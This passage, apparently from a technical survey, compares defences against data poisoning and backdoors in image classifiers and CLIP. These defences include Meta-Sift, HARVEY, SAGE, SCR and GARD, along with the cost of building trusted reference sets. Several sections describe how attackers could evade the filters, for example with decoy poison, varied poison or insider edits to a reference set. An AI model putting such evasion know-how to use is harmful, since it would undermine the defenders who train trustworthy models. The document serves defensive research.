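Zeng and colleagues also tested Meta-Sift against attackers who know how it works. In one test, they added faint noise to the poisoned images to lower their loss on a clean model. In another, they used the noise to raise the weights that Meta-Sift had given those images. The top 1,000 images were still clean in both tests. However, these attackers could only disguise existing kinds of poison. FLIP, which came out later, chooses which labels to change, and a dog photograph relabelled as a cat may cause little disagreement between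 the two parts if the dog already looks like a cat.

The assumption of a clean majority also has to hold in every class, because Meta-Sift picks images class by class. Zeng and colleagues consider it impractical to poison a majority, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10, with its 5,000 images per class. But in a rare class with only 20 clean images, an attacker needs just 21 poisoned ones to form a majority.

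Even a clean selection may be unrepresentative. The highest-scoring images kept a high weight after cropping, rotation and blurring, so they are probably clearer and more typical than average. Zeng and colleagues think this is why some repairs worked slightly better with Meta-Sift's images than with random clean ones. But calibrating a detector on unusually typical images could set its alarm threshold too low.

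### A good selector can be a poor filter

*SAGE* reports a later test in which Meta-Sift did much worse. The researchers deleted the 1,000 images it ranked worst and trained on the remaining 49,000, instead of keeping only the 1,000 it ranked best. CIFAR-10 contained 500 poisoned images, and the deleted images included, on average, between 24 and 105 of them, depending on the attack. A random 1,000 would have included ten on average. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs, Meta-Sift found about 3 of 250 poisoned images, hardly more than the 2.5 expected by chance.

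Both sets of results can be right, because they test opposite ends of the same ranking. Suppose the 500 poisoned images are all in the middle. The top thousand images would then be clean, and the bottom thousand would be blurred, odd or accidentally mislabelled photographs. To choose a reference set, the method only has to be right about the images it is surest are clean, but to filter the dataset it has to find nearly all the poison, including the images that look most ordinary.

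The later test is therefore consistent with the claim that Meta-Sift can build a small clean set, but it shows that a defender can't use the method in reverse to clean a training set. Attacks still succeeded 15–60% of the time after the filtering, and for one of the three attacks the filtering made no difference.

### Learning the backdoor in order to remove it

Other methods skip the reference set and deal with the poison during training. Of the 183 defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, 33% work at this stage, while nearly 60% act on a finished model.

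An influential early example is Anti-Backdoor Learning, from 2021. It relies on the observation that a network learns a simple trigger faster than it learns what a truck or a deer looks like. Early in training, the poisoned images therefore tend to have the lowest loss. The method exaggerates this difference with the training objective

sign(L − γ) · L,

where L is an image's loss and γ is a limit. Training lowers the loss of an image while it is above γ and raises it again once it falls below. Clean images tend to hover around the limit, and quickly learned poisoned ones drop under it. After 20 passes, the defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and continues training on the rest. The defender then trains the model to get the set-aside images wrong, which is meant to erase the backdoor.

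*Two Sides of the Same Coin* retested this method against six attacks. With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the method cut average attack success from almost 100% to 11%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 88.5%. One attack, which bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, still succeeded 56% of the time, and on other datasets some attacks remained almost fully effective. The best γ differs between attacks. The researchers tried six values and reported the best result for each case, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the attack.

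The same paper proposes HARVEY, which takes the idea further. Most earlier methods in this group tried to train a model that recognises clean images. HARVEY trains one that is as thoroughly backdoored as possible and uses it to find the poison:

1. Train a model on all the data for 20 passes. Provisionally treat the half of the images that it has learned best as poisoned.
2. Start a new model and train it on that half. Then train it briefly to get the other half wrong, so that it forgets ordinary images and keeps the backdoor.
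3. Run this model on the whole dataset. Count an image as poisoned if the model gives its recorded label a probability above 50%. Take the best-learned half of those images, top up any class that has almost disappeared, and train the model on them in the next round. Do this for 20 rounds.
4. By now the model also accepts many clean images of the attacker's target class. Use the model from the first round, which still knows something about ordinary images, to pick these out and put them back.
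5. Train the final model on everything that isn't in the poisoned group.

In the main tests, which used six attacks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and German road signs, HARVEY brought attack success below 2% every time. Average clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an undefended model's. The procedure took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training. It also discards many clean images. Against the pasted square from *BadNets*, it removed all 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,000 clean ones, but a network trained on the remaining 41,000 lost only half a point of accuracy. When the data contained no poison, HARVEY reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

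Five of the six attacks poisoned 10% of the dataset, though the paper reports similar success at lower rates. The sixth, the only clean-label attack, altered half of the target class in CIFAR-10, or about 2,500 images. *Narcissus*, which can work with 25, was not tested. Against the bending attack on CIFAR-10, HARVEY missed 1.5% of the poison, or about 73 images. That was too few to keep this backdoor working, but nearly three times as many as *Narcissus* can work with.

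One of the perfect scores is also weak evidence that the backdoor was removed. On Tiny ImageNet, the clean-label attack poisoned every image of the target class, and HARVEY removed 99% of them, leaving about five of the class's 500 images. The final model therefore had almost no basis for predicting this class, so an attack success rate of 0% would be expected whether or not any trace of the backdoor remained. Overall accuracy didn't reveal the loss because the class was only one of 200.

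### When poison is not the easiest thing to learn

HARVEY and Anti-Backdoor Learning both assume that poison is easier to learn than clean data, while Meta-Sift looks for images with a high loss. These approaches are compatible because they concern different models. A stop sign with the yellow square, labelled "speed limit", has a high loss on a network that has never seen the square, but a network that trains on hundreds of such images soon learns to predict that label from the square.

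The assumption that poisoned images are easy to learn doesn't fit poison without a simple shared pattern. Zeng and colleagues tested a way of choosing clean images that follows from this assumption. They trained a network for five passes and picked the images it had learned least well. When the attacker had flipped labels at random, this selection contained about 4.5 times as many wrong labels as a random one, because wrong labels are also hard to learn. Under *Narcissus*, 18% of the images chosen from the target class were poisoned, compared with 10% for a random choice. These results show that images a model is slow to learn aren't necessarily clean. They don't show that HARVEY would fail, because it looks for the easiest images rather than the hardest. But HARVEY would probably keep most of FLIP's flipped labels, since those images contain no trigger to learn.

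The paper on HARVEY tests one attacker who knows the method. This attacker copies a single clean photograph many times, which creates a second group of images that are very easy to learn. HARVEY still held attack success to 2.6% or less, though clean accuracy fell to 88–92%. The paper doesn't test a more direct attack, which would make the poison itself harder to learn. Such an attack might work, since when the researchers doubled one of HARVEY's settings, the reference model learned two of the subtler triggers less well and the method began missorting some images that contained them.

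### SAGE and the value of two known poisons

In the example with two clusters of measurements, one verified value was enough to choose between the candidates, because they differed on it. Verified clean photographs can't distinguish a clean model from a backdoored one, because both classify nearly all of them the same way. The models classify images with the trigger differently, so a defender needs an example of the poison to tell the models apart.

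*SAGE* builds a filter on this principle. The defender has 22 verified examples from the suspect dataset. Twenty are clean, two from each class of CIFAR-10, and two are known to be poisoned. This is far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE only measures similarity. Its features come from a network that the researchers trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. For each remaining image, the method calculates

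score = (sum of wⱼ over the verified poisons) ÷ (sum of wⱼ over all the verified examples),

where wⱼ = exp(τ × similarity to verified example j), and τ controls how much more the closest examples count. An image goes if its score is 0.5 or more, which means that the two poisons together outweigh the twenty clean examples.

The researchers first tested SAGE against three clean-label attacks that use no trigger. In these attacks, the attacker alters training images so that the model gets one particular test image wrong. SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, and it deleted no more than 2% of the dataset. The attacks succeeded in 15–100% of trials without a defence and in 0–5% with SAGE, which is at most one success in the 20 trials run for each setting.

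Two methods that use no verified examples also kept attack success low in these tests. Deep k-NN, a nearest-neighbour test, found at most 219 of the 500 poisoned images but still reduced attack success to 0–20%. EPIC reduced it to 0–15% but deleted 18–40% of the training data. A defender could therefore stop these particular attacks nearly as well without SAGE, whose clearest advantage is that it finds the poison without discarding much else.

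SAGE did less well against clean-label backdoors, where the attacker had altered 10% of one class:

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after SAGE | Clean accuracy after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91.2% | 13.1% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% |

The three "Wicked" attacks use older triggers but carefully choose which images to put them on. Only one of the competing defences did better against them, and it left a model with about 50% clean accuracy. Even so, a backdoor that works 46% of the time is a serious problem, because an attacker who can show a camera the same sticker twice would often succeed.

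SAGE also needs trusted data: 22 images correctly marked as poisoned or clean, and a feature network trained on unpoisoned data. The researchers didn't test what happens if a poisoned image is marked as clean, but the formula allows a rough estimate. Suppose a poisoned image is equally similar to all the other poisoned ones and much less similar to everything else. With two verified poisons and no mistakes, its score is close to 1. If one of the twenty "clean" examples is really poisoned, the score drops to about two thirds, and SAGE still removes the image. If two are poisoned, the score drops to just under a half, and SAGE keeps the image.

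The choice of clean examples also matters. When the researchers picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE needed about five verified poisons to find most of the others. It also deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, up from about 200.

### Where verified poison could come from

In the experiments, the researchers made the poison themselves, so they could take two examples from their own list. For a real defender, the paper suggests doing forensic work, investigating incidents, and having experts or crowds inspect the data.

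Inspection is the least promising of these. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, an inspector who recognises every poisoned image has to look at about 200 images to find two. Annotators like those in Zeng and colleagues' study would have to look at about 1,400, and they would also raise about 130 false alarms. The defender could not tell the two poisoned images from the false alarms without already having a way to recognise poison. For an attack with 25 poisoned images in 50,000, the annotators would have to look at nearly 29,000 images to find two.

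An incident offers better evidence. If a car misreads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it, engineers can search the training data for yellow squares, and any image with a yellow square and the wrong label is almost certainly poisoned. But with a trigger that obvious, they hardly need SAGE to find the rest. SAGE would be more useful when the alteration is faint. The engineers might then compare suspicious files with the original photographs, or discover that an attacker had bought one of the expired domains in a list of links. Altered images from that domain would count as verified poison, and SAGE could look for similar images from domains nobody suspects yet.

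All of these routes require somebody to notice something wrong first. They also yield examples of only one attack, and SAGE assumes that the remaining poison resembles them. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though somewhat less effective, and the paper leaves that test for later. More simply, the attacker could plant a few crude poisoned images for the defender to find. The defender would then remove everything that resembled them and leave the other poisoned images in the data.

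## In-house curated data compared with outside data

Meta-Sift and SAGE both take their trusted examples from the dataset under suspicion. An organisation can also produce trusted examples in-house, with its own staff taking the photographs, labelling them and controlling the storage. Outside data comes from public datasets, web crawls or vendors. Few organisations could photograph a whole training set themselves, so most would have to train on outside data and could only choose whether to build the reference set in-house.

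### The strongest case for each

The best argument for in-house reference data is that it keeps the reference set away from whoever poisoned the training set. In the tests where a few bad images ruined the repair of a backdoored model, those images carried the same trigger as the backdoor. A defender who draws both datasets from one public pool gives the attacker a chance to plant the same trigger in both. When staff take their own photographs, an outsider can't add a digital trigger without help from inside.

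Staff who photograph a snow-covered stop sign also know its true class, which a later checker can't recover from the image. If they keep the original camera file, comparing every later copy with it would expose even the faint alterations that professional annotators mostly miss. They can also use the camera that the finished car will use.

Outside data can be more varied than data curated in-house. A public dataset may contain signs from hundreds of towns, in weather and lighting that a small team would never encounter, and it costs little to download. Anyone can also check it or repeat a test on it. Two separate teams found thousands of wrong labels in ImageNet, which outsiders could hardly have done with a private dataset. For a published robustness score, openness probably matters more than purity, because readers can allow for known errors but not for errors that nobody outside can look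 for.

### How many examples a defence needs

In-house data is expensive, so it matters how little of it a defence needs. Yang and colleagues tested SCR, a detector that compares each image with clean images of its class, using 3 to 50 clean references per class. Detection improved up to about 30 references and then levelled off, while false alarms kept falling.

They blame the poor results with very few references partly on an unreliable alarm limit. The size of that effect follows from their formula, which places the limit a certain number of standard deviations above the mean reference score. With fewer scores to estimate from, that number has to be larger:

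| References per class | Limit, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.4 |

With three references, the test misses a poisoned image unless it scores eight standard deviations above the mean. Beyond 30 references, this threshold hardly changes. The formula is designed to give the same 1% false-alarm rate for any number of references, so false alarms probably keep falling because additional references better cover the normal variety within each class, which is the other reason Yang and colleagues give.

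Thirty per class makes 300 images for CIFAR-10, but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet with its 200 classes. That is 6% of the whole dataset.

Repair methods need reference images for a different reason. The model trains on them again, and it can forget whatever they leave out. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the smallest shift in the network's last internal layer that would push every reference image into one class. For the attacker's class, this shift is unusually small. They then train the model to give the correct label even when they apply the shift. Averaged over six attacks, clean accuracy depended on the size of the reference set as follows:

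| Dataset | Before repair | Reference set 1% of training data | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.73% | 90.64% | 92.24% | 92.55% |
| German road signs (43 classes) | 94.23% | 70.17% | 93.94% | 94.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 62.16% | 56.73% | 58.88% | 55.08% |

Average attack success stayed below 3% throughout and was zero with the smallest road-sign set. A defender who measured only attack success would have been satisfied with that model, even though it misread three signs in ten.

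The researchers attribute the collapse to the complexity of the road-sign data. The number of images per class doesn't explain it, because 1% gives about nine images per class for road signs and only five for Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy fell much less. The weight they gave to backdoor removal may have contributed. It was four times as heavy for road signs as for CIFAR-10 and twenty times as heavy as for Tiny ImageNet, and they found that a heavier weight lowers accuracy. A weight that works with 2,000 images may be too heavy for 400.

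A larger reference set isn't always better, even when all of its images are clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a 10% set did worse than a 5% set. This may be a side effect of the method, because the shift has to work on every reference image, so adding images can make it larger but never smaller. Training a model to withstand a larger shift would then reduce its accuracy more.

GARD, the repair method for CLIP, needed much more data against one attack than another. Wang and colleagues tried four sizes of reference set against BadCLIP, whose trigger is a small patch, and BadVision, whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image:

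| Clean images | Per class | Attack success after repair, BadCLIP | Attack success after repair, BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 14.62% | 87.59% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 3.75% | 61.10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.10% | 15.91% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.82% | 0.63% |

In the contamination test on the same method, one poisoned image among 20,000 clean ones left BadCLIP's attack success at 19.03%. The method did better against BadCLIP with only 1,000 images, all of them clean. Against BadVision, however, 1,000 clean images were nearly useless. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used therefore needs a dataset that is both large and free of poisoned images.

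There is less evidence on other methods. De-Pois, a poison detector, assumes by default that a fifth of the training data is verified. According to *SAGE*, its accuracy and F1 score both fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrank to 0.5%. For CIFAR-10, those shares would be 10,000 and 250 images. The F1 score combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged images that are poisoned. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022) notes that I-BAU also weakens as clean examples run short. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), the defender has ten images per class of CIFAR-10, and the competing repair methods lost up to 10% of their clean accuracy because of this shortage.

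Some defences need less clean data. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) summarises each class by the average of the model's internal features for that class, then fine-tunes the model so that images don't drift towards the average of the attacker's class. Changing the amount of clean data made little difference to this method, but lowered a rival method's clean accuracy by 20% or more. The difference may arise because an average is easy to estimate from a few examples.

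### When the trusted images come from a different source

Most of these experiments draw the reference set from the same dataset as the training images. Iwahana and colleagues state this as an assumption. In-house photographs usually violate this assumption, because the staff use different cameras, photograph different roads and have different habits from the people who supplied the training data.

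Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging test in *REFINE*, a paper on preprocessing. They leave the backdoored model unchanged and train a second network to transform each image before the model receives it. They also reassign the model's outputs, so that its output for "deer" might stand for "truck". This lets the second network change images drastically, which destroys the trigger along with much else. They defended a CIFAR-10 model using images from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. Attack success fell from 100% to 1.40%, and clean accuracy from 91.18% to 88.39%.

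That result covers one simple attack, and the shift was probably mild, because CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10's own images with others shrunk from ImageNet. The method also needs no human labels, because it uses the backdoored model's own predictions, which are mostly right for clean images. The images still have to be clean, because the model would assign any image with the trigger to the attacker's class. The method also needs many clean images. When Chen and colleagues cut the number of CIFAR-10 images to a fifth, or 10,000, accuracy after repair dropped from 91.20% to 83.93%.

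GARD also tolerates some mismatches other than missing images of the attacker's target class. In a test on matching pictures with sentences, Wang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet photographs with 20,000 captioned pictures from the web. Attack success stayed below 3% for all six attacks, though clean accuracy fell by up to 7.7 percentage points.

Other defences have performed poorly. For example, the frequency detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged most clean road signs. SAGE uses features from a network trained on CIFAR-100. Against the same attack, it found all 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 but only 126 of 250 in Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has twenty times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-100 features may be only part of the reason for the lower detection rate.

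Three older repair methods for CLIP failed more severely, but the cause is harder to identify. They reduced BadVision's success rate to between 12% and 38% with 500,000 captioned web images, but it stayed between 78% and 83% with the 20,000 ImageNet photographs that GARD used. The two sets differ in both source and size. The length of training probably differed too, since ten passes over the smaller set amount to only a twenty-fifth as many updates as ten passes over the larger one. Any of these differences could be responsible. Isolating the effect of the source would require repeating the repair with 20,000 of the web images and the same number of updates.

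A defender with no suitable images could try to generate them. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* proposes reconstructing training-like images from the suspect model, so that I-BAU can run without any clean data. The defender then doesn't need to collect images, but has to trust that the reconstructed ones don't contain the backdoor.

### What the checking costs

*SAGE* argues that the cost of verification grows in proportion to the number of examples, and that subtle alterations require slow inspection of each example. Wages vary too much to give a general price, but the labour adds up quickly. The study of how well professional annotators spot poison took 48,000 judgments.

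The table below estimates how many hours it would take to check some reference sets. The estimates allow 30 seconds for a quick look at an image with its label and ten minutes for finding the original file and comparing the image with it. Both times are guesses, and a team should replace them with its own.

| Defence | Reference images | Quick look at each | Comparison with each original |
|---|---|---|---|
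| SAGE, CIFAR-10 | 22 | 11 minutes | 4 hours |
| SCR, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |
| MNTD, Neural Cleanse, I-BAU | 1,000 | 8 hours | 167 hours |
| Iwahana and colleagues, 5% of CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 21 hours | 417 hours |
| SCR, Tiny ImageNet | 6,000 | 50 hours | 1,000 hours |
| De-Pois, 20% of CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 83 hours | 1,667 hours |
| GARD, ImageNet | 20,000 | 167 hours | 3,333 hours |

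SAGE's figure leaves out the search for two poisoned images, which could take far longer than everything else. GARD's repair runs in 42.5 minutes on one graphics card, but comparing its reference images with their originals would take two people about a year. Papers that compare only computing time leave out this human work, which accounts for nearly all the time such a defence takes.

### One hundred expert hours

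Suppose a team has 100 hours to build a reference set from outside images, one in 1,000 of which is poisoned. At 30 seconds per check, the team has time for 12,000 checks. It can check 12,000 different images once each, or have several people check each image in a smaller set. It rejects an image as soon as anyone flags it.

The checkers have the same error rates as those annotators. They miss 10.8% of poison that changed both image and label and 86% of poison that changed only the image, and they wrongly flag 9.13% of clean images. The checkers err independently. Comparison with the original is assumed to be always right.

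| Plan | Images checked | Clean images kept | Chance of no poison left, if image and label changed | Chance of no poison left, if only the image changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quick look each | 12,000 | 10,900 | 27% | practically zero |
| Two quick looks each | 6,000 | 4,900 | 93% | 1% |
| Three quick looks each | 4,000 | 3,000 | 99.5% | 8% |
| One comparison with the original | 600 | 600 | 100% | 100% |

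When people can see the poison, a second review of the data offers the best trade-off between purity and dataset size. It roughly halves the set but raises the chance of a poison-free set from 27% to 93%. A third review adds much less. Repeated reviews hardly help against poison that people can't see.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. Suppose that 5% of even the visible poison is of a kind that nobody on the team would notice. If b is that share and each checker misses a share m of the rest, then k checkers together miss

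b + (1 − b)·mᵏ.

The result can't fall below b, however many people check the data. If b is 5% and the single-checker miss rate is still 10.8%, the chance of a pure set becomes 73% with two checks and 82% with three.

The best plan also depends on the defence. For SCR on ten classes, detection levels off at about 300 images, so the team has time to compare every image with its original and need not collect thousands more. GARD needs more images. Against BadCLIP, halving the set from 10,000 clean images to 5,000 raised attack success by less than two percentage points, while one poisoned image in the larger set of 20,000 raised it by 18, so checking the images a second time is worth having a smaller set. Against BadVision, however, the same halving raised attack success from 16% to 61%, so no way of dividing the 100 hours works well against both attacks.

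The last plan is the most secure, but it needs trustworthy originals. The oldest available copy of a picture from the web may already contain the attacker's pattern, whereas staff who took their own photographs have the camera files, so this plan favours in-house data most clearly. Rejecting every image that anyone flags can also make the set less representative, because the clean images lost this way are probably the blurred, snowy or unusual ones.

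### What can go wrong inside

An insider can do more damage per image than an outsider. Planting the BadCLIP backdoor took 1,500 poisoned pairs out of 500,000 training pairs, but changing two images in GARD's reference set was then enough to keep the backdoor mostly working. The insider would have to know the trigger and the target class, which in practice means working with the person who planted the backdoor. But changing two files in a folder is much easier than getting 1,500 images into a web crawl. A small reference set shared by several defences is also an obvious target.

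Hiring contractors to label the images brings back part of the risk of using outside data, especially if one firm labels the whole set. An attacker could also corrupt labels through the labelling software. Many tools save time by suggesting labels from an existing model, and a tired annotator may accept most of them. If that model has a backdoor, it will suggest the attacker's class for exactly the images that carry the trigger. Turning off suggestions for the reference set would remove this problem but slow the work somewhat.

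In-house data can be misleading even when everyone involved is honest. If a company photographs all its signs in a town that puts yellow inspection stickers on them, the stickers will be in its own data, and its staff may be too used to them to notice. If the same people write the labelling instructions, take the photographs and check the labels, one misunderstanding can affect every image, and a second check by a colleague with the same training won't catch it.

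In-house sets also become outdated. A set from five years ago may lack new sign designs or show the noise of an older camera, so an alarm threshold calibrated on it could flag ordinary new photographs. Adding new images every year would help, provided they go through the same checks as the old ones.

Even when a company truthfully reports 95% robust accuracy on a private test set, outsiders can't tell whether the images were easy, the labels wrong or the attacks weak. But keeping the images secret also prevents attackers from preparing for them. A company might therefore report scores on both a public set and a private one, and explain any large gap between them.

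### Mixed arrangements

The most common compromise, used by MW-Net, SCR and SAGE, is to combine a small verified set with a large outside pool. In-house staff check the few hundred images where purity matters most, and the outside pool adds variety. The verified set has to cover every class, since SAGE produced many more false alarms when its examples were drawn at random.

Public pretrained networks can make a small core dataset more useful. Adithya A and colleagues map their class averages into the feature space of DINOv1, a network trained on a large image collection, and find that this preserves clean accuracy better. Using such a network still means relying on outside data. GARD exists because attackers can put backdoors into widely shared image models, so a defender who uses one should get it from its original publisher and check its hash.

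Having two people label each image helps against both carelessness and deliberate mislabelling by insiders, as long as their judgements are independent. Two people at the same desk with the same instructions tend to make the same mistakes. An in-house expert and an outside annotator are less likely to, and a dishonest labeller would have to recruit the other. The team can send disagreements to a third person. It should also recheck a sample of the images on which the two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

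A defender could also keep two reference sets from different sources and run the same detector with each. If SCR flags 400 images with one set and 30 with the other, poison in the second set may have raised SCR's detection threshold. A mismatch between one of the sets and the training data could produce the same gap, so the team would still have to inspect the images that only one run flagged. This doubles the labelling work, but it can reveal a contaminated reference set even if nobody knows the trigger.

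A third party can hold a private test set and return only scores. This suits the situation in the *BadNets* paper, where a customer has to judge a model that an outside firm trained, because neither side can adjust the test in its own favour. The third party can publish a hash of the set in advance, to show later that it didn't change the images, and let an auditor inspect the labels in confidence. It has to limit how often a developer may submit models, because the developer can gradually work out from the scores which answers are marked correct. Scores alone are no use for repairing a model. The third party would have to hand over its images or run the repair itself, which requires the developer to hand over the model.
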